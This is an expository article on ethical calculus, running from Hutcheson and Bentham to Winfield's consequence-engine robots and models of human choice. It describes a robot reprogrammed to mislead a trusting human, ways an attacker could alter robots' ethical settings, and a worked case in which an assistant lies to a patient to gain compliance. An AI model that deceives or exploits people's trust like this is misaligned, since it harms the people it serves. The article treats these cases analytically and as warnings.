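# Ethical calculus: using computer models of people to predict their behaviour and guide an AI's decisions

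## What an ethical calculus is and why it needs predictions of people

An ethical calculus is a procedure for deciding what to do by calculation. Someone lists the possible actions, estimates how each would affect people, puts a value on those effects and compares the totals. Writers have used the term loosely, applying it to equations that grade a person's character, methods for adding up pleasures and pains and, most broadly, any way of settling a case that a moral code does not cover.

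An AI using an ethical calculus decides how to treat people in two stages. It first uses a model of a person, which is a program that takes a situation and returns how likely a given person is to respond in each possible way. The AI then chooses the action whose predicted results have the highest value. Both stages have precursors in eighteenth-century moral philosophy, where the need to predict people arose almost as soon as philosophers began calculating the value of actions.

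### Hutcheson's equations and Bentham's sum

In *The moral arithmetic*, Levy-Eichel (2021) traces the term "moral arithmetic" to the Third Earl of Shaftesbury, an English philosopher of the late seventeenth century. Levy-Eichel argues that the theologians and philosophers who first brought mathematics into ethics did so to combat ideas of self-interest, although calculation and selfishness now seem naturally linked.

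Francis Hutcheson (1694–1746), an Irish-born philosopher who taught at Glasgow, took Shaftesbury's side in that quarrel. The subtitle of his 1725 book, *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue*, included the phrase "an Attempt to introduce a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its entry *Francis Hutcheson*. The book's basic equation is M = B × A, where M is the "moment of good", the amount of public good a person produces, B is the person's benevolence and A is their ability. Dividing by ability gives B = M/A. If the person also stood to gain from the act, their private interest I is subtracted from M, so that B = (M − I)/A. If the act went against their interest, I is added, so that B = (M + I)/A. Hutcheson was very pleased that, by this measure, a shopkeeper with few means who does all the good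 those means allow scores as high as a prince.

Hutcheson's equations work back from a known result to the motive behind it, so they can be used to judge the agent but not to choose an action. He cut them from the fourth edition of 1738 because they "appear'd useless, and were disagreeable to some Readers".

The paragraphs just before the equations have lasted better. In them, Hutcheson gave a rule for choosing among actions: "that Action is best, which procures the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers". In the second edition of 1726, he also explained what counts as a consequence. He counted every event that would not otherwise have happened, including foreseeable foolish acts by other people. An act that is good in itself may be wrong if others will probably treat it as a precedent for bad acts, or if it will provoke such acts. The modernised text on the website Early Modern Texts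 adds the example of an orphanage whose founding provokes radicals to bomb a hospital. In such cases, Hutcheson wrote, one has to compute the probability on both sides. He used the same reasoning to explain why a law may forbid a whole class of acts when a few of them would be useful. The lawmaker has to allow for people misjudging which few.

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who built utilitarianism into a system, turned the rule into a procedure. Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) lists seven circumstances that fix the value of a pleasure or pain:

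- its intensity;
- its duration;
- its certainty;
- its nearness in time;
- its fecundity, the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow;
- its purity, the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not;
- its extent, the number of people it reaches.

To judge an act, we start with one of the people it most directly affects. We add up the pleasures it brings that person, immediate and later, and subtract the pains to get a balance. Then we do the same for everyone else and sum the balances.

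Certainty, fecundity and purity are all probabilities, so much of Bentham's list consists of forecasts. Bentham also noticed that the intensity of a pleasure is hard to forecast. Buyers price land by how long they will hold it, how sure they are of getting it and how soon, but not by the intensity of the pleasure it will give, because that depends on how a particular owner will use it. A model of a person is an attempt to predict these individual differences. Bentham had no such model. He did not expect anyone to carry out the full process before every moral judgement, but he thought it should be kept in view as a standard.

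### The procedure as a formula

In modern notation the whole procedure fits on one line:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid a)\, V(a,h)$$

The letter *a* stands for an action open to the AI, and *h* for a human response to it, such as agreeing or refusing, or stepping aside or walking on. The possible responses must exclude one another and cover every case, so that their probabilities add up to 1. *P*(*h* | *a*) is the model's probability that the person responds with *h* if the AI does *a*. *V*(*a*, *h*) is a number for how good that combination of action and response is. To find an action's expected value, the AI multiplies the value of each combination by the probability of the response and adds the products. "Arg max" means picking the action with the highest expected value, here written *a*\*. Some experimental robots already carry out this whole procedure.

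Suppose an AI assistant can either remind a person to take a medicine or say nothing. According to its model, the person takes the medicine with probability 0.8 after a reminder and 0.5 without one. Taking the medicine is worth 10, skipping it is worth 0, and the nuisance of a reminder subtracts 2 whether or not the person takes it.

| Action | Person takes it | Person skips it | Expected value |
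|---|---|---|---|
| Remind | 0.8 × (10 − 2) = 6.4 | 0.2 × (0 − 2) = −0.4 | 6 |
| Stay silent | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 5 |

So the assistant sends the reminder. But suppose the model's forecast is too high and the true chance after a reminder is 0.65. Reminding is then worth 4.5 and silence is still worth 5, so the assistant should have stayed silent. The break-even chance is 0.7, where 10 × 0.7 − 2 equals 5. The assistant made the wrong choice entirely because of the forecast, since its arithmetic was correct.

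The right action depends on the treatment effect, the difference an intervention makes compared with what would have happened without it. In the model this is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and a reminder is worth the nuisance only if the effect exceeds 0.2. A model that overstates both chances by the same amount therefore still picks the right action, but two small errors in opposite directions can make it pick the wrong one. If the true chances are 0.74 with a reminder and 0.56 without, each figure in the model is off by only 0.06, yet sending no reminder is better, by 5.6 to 5.4.

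With more than one person, *h* becomes a combination of everyone's responses. Twenty people with two options each can respond in 1,048,576 ways. If the value of an outcome is the sum of each person's share, as Bentham assumed, the AI can do a separate calculation for each person, provided that the probabilities account for people's influence on one another. If the value also depends on how evenly the benefits are distributed, as egalitarian critics of utilitarianism hold, the AI needs the probabilities of whole combinations.

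### Where the values come from

The model supplies only *P*. If the value of taking the medicine drops from 10 to 5 and every prediction stays the same, reminding scores 2 and silence scores 2.5. Records of when people take their pills can't establish whether 5 or 10 is the right value.

Philosophers disagree about what should go into *V*. Bentham put in pleasure and pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on consequentialism describes others who put in knowledge, people's capabilities or respect for rights, and some who hold that certain values can't be compared at all, in which case no single number can represent them. *V* also depends on how much each person's good counts. Hutcheson allowed the "Dignity, or moral Importance" of a few people to make up for the larger number of others, and no forecast could supply that moral weighting.

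A programmer can settle all this without noticing. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) argues that the aim of building "beneficial AI" implies an ethics of consequences. It also argues that reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can, brings in a crude form of hedonism without saying so. This second claim seems too strong in general, since a reward can stand for anything a programmer knows how to score, including a kept promise. But the underlying worry holds up, because a system that maximises a number has a *V* whether or not anyone wrote down what it was supposed to mean.

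### What exactly the model predicts

A model of a person can predict conduct (what the person will do), wishes (what the person wants), or reflective approval (what the person would endorse with good information and time to think). These often differ. For example, someone may be likely to skip tonight's dose of medicine and may want the assistant to keep quiet, but may still approve of a nightly reminder when thinking calmly with the doctor's explanation in mind.

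Moral philosophy has a similar split. Preference utilitarians, who hold that what matters is whether people get what they prefer, must choose between the preferences people actually have and the "idealized" ones they would have if they were better informed and thought more clearly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* tentatively favours the latter.

Predictions of what people will do go directly into *P*(*h* | *a*). Predictions of their wishes and approval mostly affect *V*, and only after somebody has decided that wishes, or considered approval, should count. That is a moral decision with its own difficulties, and it is easy to make the mistake of skipping it and inferring people's values from their behaviour. Missing half the doses, for example, does not show that a person partly wants to be ill.

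*P*(*h* | *a*) can also mean either the probability of *h* in cases where the AI does *a*, or the probability of *h* if the AI were to do *a*. The formula needs the second, including for actions that the AI never takes. The two could differ if, for example, an app sent reminders only to forgetful users, and 55% of them took their medicine, compared with 85% of the other users, who never needed a reminder. A model trained on these records would forecast quite well as long as the app carried on as before. But it would also associate reminders with missed doses, and an AI that used this association to choose its actions would stop sending them, even if only 30% of the forgetful users would take their medicine without them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes consequences in general as the things that happen if you do one thing rather than the alternatives, which need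 not be actual outcomes. A model's accuracy in forecasting therefore doesn't prove that it can accurately predict the effects of acting differently.

An ethical calculus could avoid predicting people by not counting their responses as consequences of the AI's actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who gives a friend steak knives. The pattern on them reminds her of something horrible her husband did, and she stabs him to death. Most people, and the law, would say that she caused the death and the giver did not, because her voluntary act came in between. A theory that excluded such consequences and counted only "proximate" ones would need much less prediction. But according to the encyclopedia, nobody seems to have developed one, and it would depart a long way from traditional consequentialism, which counts everything that would not have happened without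 the act. If an AI assistant reminded a patient to take a pill, such a theory would also ignore any benefit or harm that followed, because the patient decided whether to take it.

### How far a moral theory depends on the forecast

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, so forecasts matter at every step. When a forecast is wrong, it can be unclear what kind of mistake the agent made. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on consequentialism describes a woman who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, but the bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. Buying the ticket was wrong, though blameless, if rightness depends on actual results, but it was right if rightness depends on expected results.

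The same test applies to the assistant that predicted a probability of 0.8 when the true probability was 0.65. Its reminder was right given the consequences it foresaw, but wrong given the objective odds. Whether it was right given what was reasonably foreseeable depends on whether a check of the model would have exposed the error. In Hutcheson's account, when someone does harm that a serious examination would have revealed in advance, the guilt lies in the earlier neglect. For an AI, that guilt would fall on whoever put the model to use without testing it.

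Most consequentialists do not recommend calculating before each act. They hold that having the best consequences is what makes an act right, and leave open how people should make decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to golf, where the ball obeys the laws of physics without the golfer working through them. People who try to calculate utilities often get them badly wrong, and Brad Hooker explains in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* why consequentialists should therefore tell people to decide mainly by rules.

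That advice applies only partly to machines. A computer will not make mistakes in addition, and a programmer can keep it from favouring particular people. But faster arithmetic does not correct a bad estimate of how a person will react, which was the fault in the reminder case. Following rules instead still requires forecasts, because a consequentialist chooses rules by their expected effects, and those depend on how people would follow, bend and misunderstand them.

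A duty-based (deontological) view gives forecasts a smaller role. It holds that some acts are wrong whatever good would come of them, so the agent rules those out first and compares expected values only among the remaining options. The usual illustration is Transplant, in which a surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth, who is in for routine tests, and distributing the organs. Comparing the number of lives saved and lost would favour the operation, but a duty-based surgeon would rule it out without making that comparison.

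A consequentialist can try to reach the same verdict by changing *V*, for instance by counting a killing as worse than five ordinary deaths. But this fails in a variant from the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, where the five are dying because someone tried to murder them. There will be five killings if they die and one if the surgeon operates, so the revised *V* still favours operating.

The difference matters in small cases too. Suppose the medicine assistant has a third option, falsely telling the patient that the doctor has called and is worried, and the model predicts a 0.95 chance that the patient will then take the pill. With the original values, the lie scores 7.5 and the honest reminder 6. A consequentialist who thinks deception is bad in itself can subtract a penalty for it, and any penalty above 1.5 makes the honest reminder score higher. But if the value of the medicine rises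 from 10 to 100, as for a drug that keeps the patient alive, the lie scores 93 against 78, and the penalty must exceed 15. Whether the assistant lies therefore depends on the stakes and on the model's estimate of 0.95. If a rule against deceiving the patient has already excluded the false message, the assistant can't send it whatever the stakes or the estimate, and it uses the forecasts only to choose between an honest reminder and silence.

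Even so, a duty-based agent needs predictions because it cannot apply some duties without them. To follow a duty not to endanger people, for example, it needs some idea of what people will do next.

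## Robots that simulate a person before they act

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at the University of the West of England, has built small robots that carry out the whole procedure of forecasting, scoring and choosing. They are a good first example because they predict only where somebody will be a few seconds from now, so a reader can check every step by hand.

### The consequence engine

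Engineers routinely try out a robot's control program in a simulator before they run it on the real machine. Winfield put the simulator inside the robot's control system and kept it running while the robot moved. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call the result a consequence engine. It works in a loop:

1. Sensors locate the robot, the people near it and any hazards.
2. The engine copies their positions and headings into the simulator.
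3. For each action open to the robot, the simulator runs forward to find where everyone would end up.
4. The engine scores the danger in each outcome, separately for the robot and for each person.
5. A rule ranks the actions by their scores. Once the engine has tested them all, it passes the ranking to the robot's ordinary controller.

The loop then starts again from updated positions. The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so it can simulate about 300 seconds of movement in half a second. That is enough to test 30 possible actions for 10 seconds each, or 15 actions for 20 seconds each.

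The engine runs alongside the controller, and without it the robot would still drive about but couldn't predict the results of its actions. On the website Robohub, Winfield compares the engine to a governor that rules out certain actions. That is enough for a robot that only has to avoid accidents. A robot that rescues people also needs a source of new actions, because driving to its destination wouldn't normally involve blocking somebody's path. The 2014 robot generated these actions by treating every point on a grid as a possible destination.

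### A person walking towards a hole

Imagine a robot and a person both heading for a deep hole, which the person has not noticed. The robot can do four things. Winfield and colleagues score the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
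| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and person collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous to the person, ignoring the danger to itself. Here the person's danger scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot chooses the action that scores 4 and moves ahead and to the right. It bumps into the person, who does not fall.

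Each simulation returns a single outcome, which the robot treats as certain, so every probability in the expected-value formula is 1 or 0. The values put the person strictly first. Adding the two columns would lead to the same choice here, since the collision totals 8 and the alternatives total 10, 20 and 10. But if the collision did 7 points of damage to the robot, its total would be 11, and a robot that minimised the sum would stand still and let the person fall. The published rule would still choose the collision. It would also send the robot into the hole to reduce the person's danger from 2 to 1, because it sets no limit on how much damage the robot should accept for a small gain in the person's safety.

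Winfield and colleagues note that the rule closely matches the First Law of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The two halves of that law conflict at the edge of the hole, and the robot resolves the conflict by choosing the lesser harm. A robot absolutely forbidden to strike anyone would have ruled out "ahead right" whatever its score.

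### One person to save, then two

In the experiments, the robot with the engine, called A after Asimov, was an e-puck, a small wheeled research robot. A second e-puck, H, played the person. The hole was a 60 cm square marked out in software on a 220 by 180 cm floor, and H could not detect it. H drove straight ahead and turned away from obstacles. A camera system tracked the robots, and the simulator ran on a laptop because it needed more computing power than an e-puck has.

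On its own, A always reached its destination without entering the hole. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route and drove at H, which swerved away, and A then carried on. This worked in every run. A's model assumed that H would move in a straight line. H didn't quite do so, but A took new measurements twice a second, so the error shrank as the robots approached each other. The rescue also relied on H's reflex to turn away from obstacles, whereas a real person might step round the robot and walk on into the hole.

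Winfield's team then added a second "person", H2, with both starting at the same distance from the hole. Winfield's Robohub article *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) reports 33 runs. A saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. In the 14 failures, A clearly had time to save one. The videos showed that it set off towards one robot, detected the other, turned towards that one instead and reached neither, which Winfield calls dithering. Most of the successes were due to luck. Because of small differences in starting time and position, the engine sometimes detected one robot's danger first, and A was already on its way when it detected the other's.

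A saved 22 of the 66 robots. If it had picked one at random in each run and kept going towards it, it would have saved at least 33, one per run, provided there was always time to reach it.

The talk *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015) traced the dithering to a lack of memory. Every half second the engine compares the two rescues afresh, with no record that A has already set off on one of them. When they score about the same, a tiny change in the measurements can reverse the choice, and each reversal wastes time. The talk dismisses the obvious cure, remembering the first decision and sticking to it, as "just as bad". That seems too harsh for the experiment, where sticking to a choice would easily have beaten dithering. The objection is fair where circumstances can change, for example if the first person stops of their own accord while the second speeds up. A better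 cure would be to keep the current target unless a new forecast shows that switching would do clearly more good.

None of this settles whom to save first. Winfield and colleagues could have programmed a preference but chose not to, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. A robot that stuck with whichever danger it detected first would in effect be choosing at random, which is defensible when two strangers are in equal danger.

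### Predicting others by rule or by copy

"Theory of mind" is the ability to predict and explain what other people do. There are two main accounts of how it works. According to "theory theory", we apply inborn or learned rules about how people behave. According to "simulation theory", we put ourselves in the other person's place and use our own mind to work out what they will do.

*Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes two ways a robot can predict what others will do. It can apply a simple rule, such as that they will keep moving at the same speed in the same direction, which Winfield calls a ballistic model. Or it can treat the other as a copy of itself and run its whole consequence engine from the other's position. The robots in the rescue experiments simulated themselves with their own control program but predicted the "people" with the ballistic rule.

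In an experiment on imitation, one robot watched another travel to a goal and inferred what its own goal would have been if it had taken that route. When the other robot made a detour although the direct way was open, the watcher treated the detour as part of the goal and copied it, but when an obstacle had forced the detour, the watcher went straight to the goal. This inference works because the two robots are built alike. Winfield warns that a robot able to predict itself can't necessarily predict others, which is a serious limit when it has to predict a human.

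The ballistic rule works well among people who aren't paying attention. In a corridor test, a robot with an engine had to get past five others that wandered about and only avoided obstacles. It travelled slightly farther, but the chance of any of them coming within its safety radius fell to zero. Winfield compares this to avoiding someone who is looking at a smartphone.

The rule is less reliable when the other party is also making predictions. In the pedestrian test, two robots with identical engines approached each other, and each expected the other to go straight on. They passed smoothly in four runs out of five. In the remaining run they turned into each other's path at the same moment, as strangers sometimes do on a pavement, before getting past safely. Both predictions were wrong because neither robot allowed for the other making a prediction too. All agents that predict each other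 face this difficulty.

In some of the rescue experiments, the robot could also revise its model of a person by talking. It called out "danger!", and if the robot standing in for the person answered "ok, understood", it reclassified that robot from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it walk on towards the danger. It still predicted the same path, but no longer assumed that the walker didn't know about the hazard. This is a crude way of respecting an informed choice, and its weakness is that the robot accepts the answer without checking that the person has understood. A distracted adult or a small child who said the right words would lose the robot's protection.

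### Humanoid robots that take orders

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the engine to NAO robots, which are humanoids about 60 cm tall. The experimenters placed two small tables in an arena and designated one as dangerous. The robot used the direction of the "person's" gaze to predict which table the "person" was heading for. It then evaluated up to five destinations for itself: the two tables and three points where it might intercept the "person".

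A formula turns the simulated distance *d* between a robot and the dangerous table, in metres, into a safety score:

$$I = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

The score is about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If an action leaves the person with a score of 0.75 or less, within about 36 cm of the danger, the robot rates that action by the person's safety alone. Above 0.75 the person is safe enough, and the robot rates the action by its own safety and its obedience to orders. This removes the flaw in the 2014 rule, under which even the smallest gain for the person outweighed any damage to the robot.

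The robot could now also be given orders, and its model of the person assumed that people prefer their orders to be followed. The robot therefore considered what the person wanted as well as what the person was predicted to do. In four experiments it behaved as Asimov's three laws require. Left to itself, it turned away from the dangerous table, but it walked there when ordered to. It went close to the danger to stop the person getting there. When it had an order to go elsewhere and the person was in danger, it stopped the person first and then carried out the order.

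The robot changed course only if the best option scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best, which stopped it reacting to noise in the scores. When Winfield tested the humanoid with two people in danger, it still switched from one person to the other in three trials out of five. A margin between the two best options does not discourage the robot from turning back once it has turned. To discourage that, the score would have to include a penalty for abandoning a rescue already under way.

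In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues replaced the single score with rules applied in order. Their robot compares two actions by how close each leaves the person to danger. If both leave the person far enough away, it compares them by how well they carry out its orders, and then by the danger to itself. It looks for ways to intercept the person only when none of its ordinary options is good enough. A "black box" recorder logs every forecast, comparison and choice so an investigator can reconstruct why the robot acted as it did.

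The ordered rules also let the team check the decision program by formal verification, in which software checks every combination of inputs to confirm that the program never breaks a stated rule. Verifying each law took under a minute when the robot had two possible actions. With three, the team gave up after a week. They succeeded only after adding assumptions about which inputs could occur together, and each law still took between 64 and 76 hours. The proof covers only the choice the robot makes given its forecasts, so a robot that misjudges where a person is going can follow every law and still let them come to harm.

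### The same forecasts with different values

Anyone who can edit the values can use the forecasts for a different purpose. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) demonstrated this with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One NAO played the human and had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other NAO, its assistant, knew the correct button. The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button or point at either one, and its model assumed that the human would go to whichever button it pointed at.

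For each possible action, the program calculated how well the human would do, *q*<sub>h</sub>, and how well the robot would do, *q*<sub>e</sub>. One line of code then set the value *q* that the robot tried to maximise:

| Version | Value | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q* = *q*<sub>h</sub> | Pointed to the correct button when the human was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | *q* = *q*<sub>e</sub> | Went to the correct button itself, blocking the human if necessary |
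| Aggressive | *q* = −*q*<sub>h</sub> | Pointed to the wrong button when the human was heading for the correct one |

The aggressive robot gained nothing from the human's loss. Like the ethical robot, it predicted that the human would trust its advice, and adding a minus sign was enough to make it use that trust against her. A more accurate model of people would increase both the ethical robot's ability to help and the aggressive robot's ability to harm.

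Vanderelst and Winfield list three ways this could happen outside a laboratory. A manufacturer might build in subtle ways of exploiting customers, a user or technician might change the ethical settings, or a hacker might change them across a whole fleet of driverless cars. Fixed settings would guard against careless users. Encryption, or a check with a secure server, would slow hackers down but not stop one who had stolen the keys.

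In the first version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) advocated ethical robots, so long as laws governed their use. By 2018 they had "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots, even with strong governance. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, published on Robohub, Winfield says that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but that he was no longer sure.

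The experiment shows that good forecasting does not make a robot benevolent. The case against building ethical robots also depends on their being easier to turn into weapons than other robots. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that they are, because a few rules control everything an ethical robot does. But a driverless car has to predict pedestrians' movements to avoid hitting them, much as the robot in the corridor did, so a car built without ethical rules would still make forecasts that an attacker could exploit. Their argument is more convincing as a warning against keeping all of a machine's values in one place where somebody can edit them.

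### How ethical the robot is

Winfield has never claimed much for these robots. The 2014 paper says that following part of Asimov's laws does not make a robot ethical in any sense that ethicists must accept. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield answers "not very" and calls the robot an "ethical zombie", because fixed rules compel its choices and it can't justify them afterwards. The post also quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who read the paper and thought the robot could count as ethical in a limited sense. She argued that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so the robot takes account of one kind of moral consideration, though this doesn't establish that it picks the right action all things considered.

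Winfield classes the robot as an "explicit" ethical agent, the second-highest of four categories devised by the philosopher James Moor. The lowest category covers things that have ethical effects, such as a knife, and the next covers things designed to avoid harm, such as the blunt knife that comes with an airline meal. Explicit agents reason about ethics, and "full" agents, such as adult humans, can also justify their judgements. The "explicit" label seems generous for the 2014 version, which applied a two-branch rule to a column of numbers. The version by Bremner and colleagues fits the category better because it records the reasons for each choice.

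Eleven years after the first experiments, Winfield wrote in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025) that no ethical robots were yet in real-world use and that there would probably be none for some years.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently worked on both parts of the design, the rule and the model of the person. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes an ethics module that uses obligations and their order of priority instead of scoring outcomes.

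Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, name the consequence engine as one of the closest forerunners of their own design. They object that it judges single actions or short plans, although a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result. The dithering robot is a good example, since each of its turns was reasonable at the time. Their alternative is a filter that takes the action a robot was about to perform, *u*<sub>base</sub>, and adjusts it:

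$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u} \left[ (u - u_{\text{base}})^2 + \eta\,\Psi(u) \right]$$

Ψ measures how badly an action breaks the robot's norms, and η sets how much that matters. The filter looks for an action that stays close to the original plan but breaks the norms less. Suppose the norm is to stay 2 metres away from people, each metre of shortfall adds 1 to Ψ, and the robot plans to pass at 1 metre. With η = 2 the filter moves the robot out to 2 metres, but with η = 1 it stops at 1.5. Unless η is high enough, the filter only compromises between the norm and the robot's plan. It also works one step at a time, without looking ahead. To account for later steps, Batzorig and colleagues add up task rewards and norm violations over a longer period, which could in principle penalise the time lost by dithering.

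*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) replaces the ballistic model of the person with a language model, an AI system trained to continue text. The language model simulates someone whose household robot sometimes acts without being asked. It is given the person's plans for the next two hours, what has happened so far that day and examples of the person's past behaviour. If the robot has moved the person's laptop to the sofa, for instance, the model predicts whether the person would put it back, leave it there or drop the planned step. This covers reactions that a straight-line forecast could not represent, but the model's instructions also state that the person moves things with as little effort as possible, which is itself an assumption about how people behave.

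Winfield's team programmed their simulator by hand, but many roboticists now train "world models", simulators that learn from data how a scene will develop. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that these need a theory of mind, because people change what they do in response to a robot's path. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) gives the example of a car turning left at a junction. Whether it waits, creeps forward or accelerates affects what the other drivers do. A simulator can be wrong about the options the car never takes, as with the app that reminded only forgetful users. Winfield's team avoided this problem because they had programmed H and knew how it would react to a robot in its path. A robot has to learn a real person's reactions from evidence. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) warns that when a robot misreads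 someone's state of mind and causes an accident, it will be hard to say who is responsible.

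## How a computer model of one person is built

To predict a real person's behaviour, a modeller usually starts with a general account of how people choose and fits it to evidence about that person.

Choice models use how much a person values each option to calculate how likely they are to pick it. Other methods run this calculation backwards to work out what someone values from what they did. More recently, researchers have trained language models on records of millions of choices without building in any theory of choice.

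### Picking the better option more often

The bluntest assumption is that people always pick the option they value most. It rules out even a single slip. Noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, assumes instead that people pick better options more often, but not always:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

Here *a* is an option open to the person, *U*(*a*) is how much the person values it, and β is how closely the person's choices follow those values. The sum runs over all the options. At β = 0 every option is equally likely. If two options differ in value by 1, the person picks the better one with probability 0.73 when β is 1 and 0.95 when β is 3.

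In the medicine example, a reminder raised the chance of taking a pill from 0.5 to 0.8. With β at 1, the rule gives those figures if the reminder adds about 1.39 to the value of taking the pill. The same addition would raise a reliable patient's chance only from 0.95 to 0.99, and a very reluctant patient's from 0.05 to 0.17. Neither gain reaches the 0.2 needed to justify the nuisance, so the assistant should remind only people who are neither reliable nor very reluctant. This assumes that a reminder adds the same amount for everyone, which a modeller would have to check.

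*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that researchers have used the rule to explain how people bet and how they look at advertisements. It also justifies the rule as the best way to choose for someone who starts out indifferent between the options and has limited energy to spend on finding out which is best. In this account, β stands for the energy available.

The rule has a well-known flaw. Suppose a person likes tea and coffee equally, so the rule gives each a probability of one half. If a café adds a second brand of tea that the person can't tell from the first, the rule gives each of the three drinks a probability of one third, and the predicted chance of tea rises to two thirds. Modellers therefore have to group options that people see as the same.

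Most of the work lies in specifying *U*. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used the rule to compare explanations of how people choose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, approves of them. Suppose only the most reliable expert approves of product A, and the other three approve of B. With β at 1, the three explanations predict:

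| How the person decides | Weights on the experts | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs experts by reliability | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 23% |
| Counts approvals | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 12% |
| Follows the best expert who distinguishes the products | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1 | 0.875 | 53% |

A larger β would push all these percentages further from 50, but it could not turn one explanation into another.

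### Losses, long odds and changing contexts

If *U* is simply the average amount of money a gamble pays, the rule predicts some choices badly. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to correct this, and revised it in 1992. In the revised version, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand now, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size:

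$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{for gains} \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{for losses} \end{cases}$$

People also treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A second formula turns the stated probability *p* into the weight it carries in the decision:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Kahneman and Tversky estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these figures, a person gives a 1% chance of a gain a weight of 5.5%, and values a 1% chance of winning 100 the same as a certain gain of about 3.70. A 1% risk of a side effect gets a weight of about 4%, which could lead a patient to refuse a medicine that is worth taking on the stated odds.

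A coin toss that wins 150 or loses 100 gains 25 on average, so a model that values only money predicts that people will usually accept it. Prospect theory gives it a value of about −24 and predicts that most people will refuse. The prize would have to be about 270 for a typical person to be indifferent. Using prospect theory's values in the noisy choice rule produces a model of someone whose choices depart in a consistent direction from those with the best average payoff, and who also makes random mistakes.

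Prospect theory still gives an outcome the same value in every setting. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) describes a newer theory, by Bordalo and colleagues, in which the setting changes what people attend to. A shopper values a jar of jam at α<sub>Q</sub>*q* − α<sub>P</sub>*p*, where *q* is its quality and *p* its price. In an organic farm shop, where jam seems a luxury, the weight on quality, α<sub>Q</sub>, rises. In a convenience store, where it seems a staple, the weight on price, α<sub>P</sub>, rises instead.

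Suppose a fancy jam is 4 points better than the standard one and costs 3 more. If being in a farm shop leads the shopper to give quality a weight of 1 and price a weight of 0.5, the fancy jam scores 2.5 higher than the standard one, and with β at 1 the shopper buys it 92% of the time. If being in a convenience store reverses the weights, the fancy jam scores 1 lower and the shopper buys it 27% of the time. A model fitted to the shopper's purchases in one shop would therefore predict their purchases in the other badly.

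Someone still has to estimate all these numbers for a particular person. The usual method searches for the values that make the person's recorded choices most probable. For complicated models nobody can calculate that probability directly, and approximating it can take hours or days per person. Kvam, Sokratous and colleagues (2024), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Fit, Compare, Evaluate, and Discover Computational Models*, describe a shortcut:

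1. Draw many combinations of values, for instance 100,000.
2. Simulate the choices that a person with each combination would make.
3. Train a neural network to recover the values from the simulated choices.
4. Feed the network a real person's choices and read off the estimates.

Once trained, such a network can fit models to at least 2,000 people a second. That is fast enough for a tutoring program to update its model of a student during a lesson. The estimates get worse when the real person's values are unlike those in the simulations, and faster fitting does not correct errors in the underlying theory.

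### From conduct to goals

An AI does not know what a stranger values, but it can infer the person's goal by watching what they do. Psychologists call this inverse planning. Computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning, because it infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward. Winfield's imitating robot did a crude version of this when it decided whether another robot's detour was part of that robot's goal.

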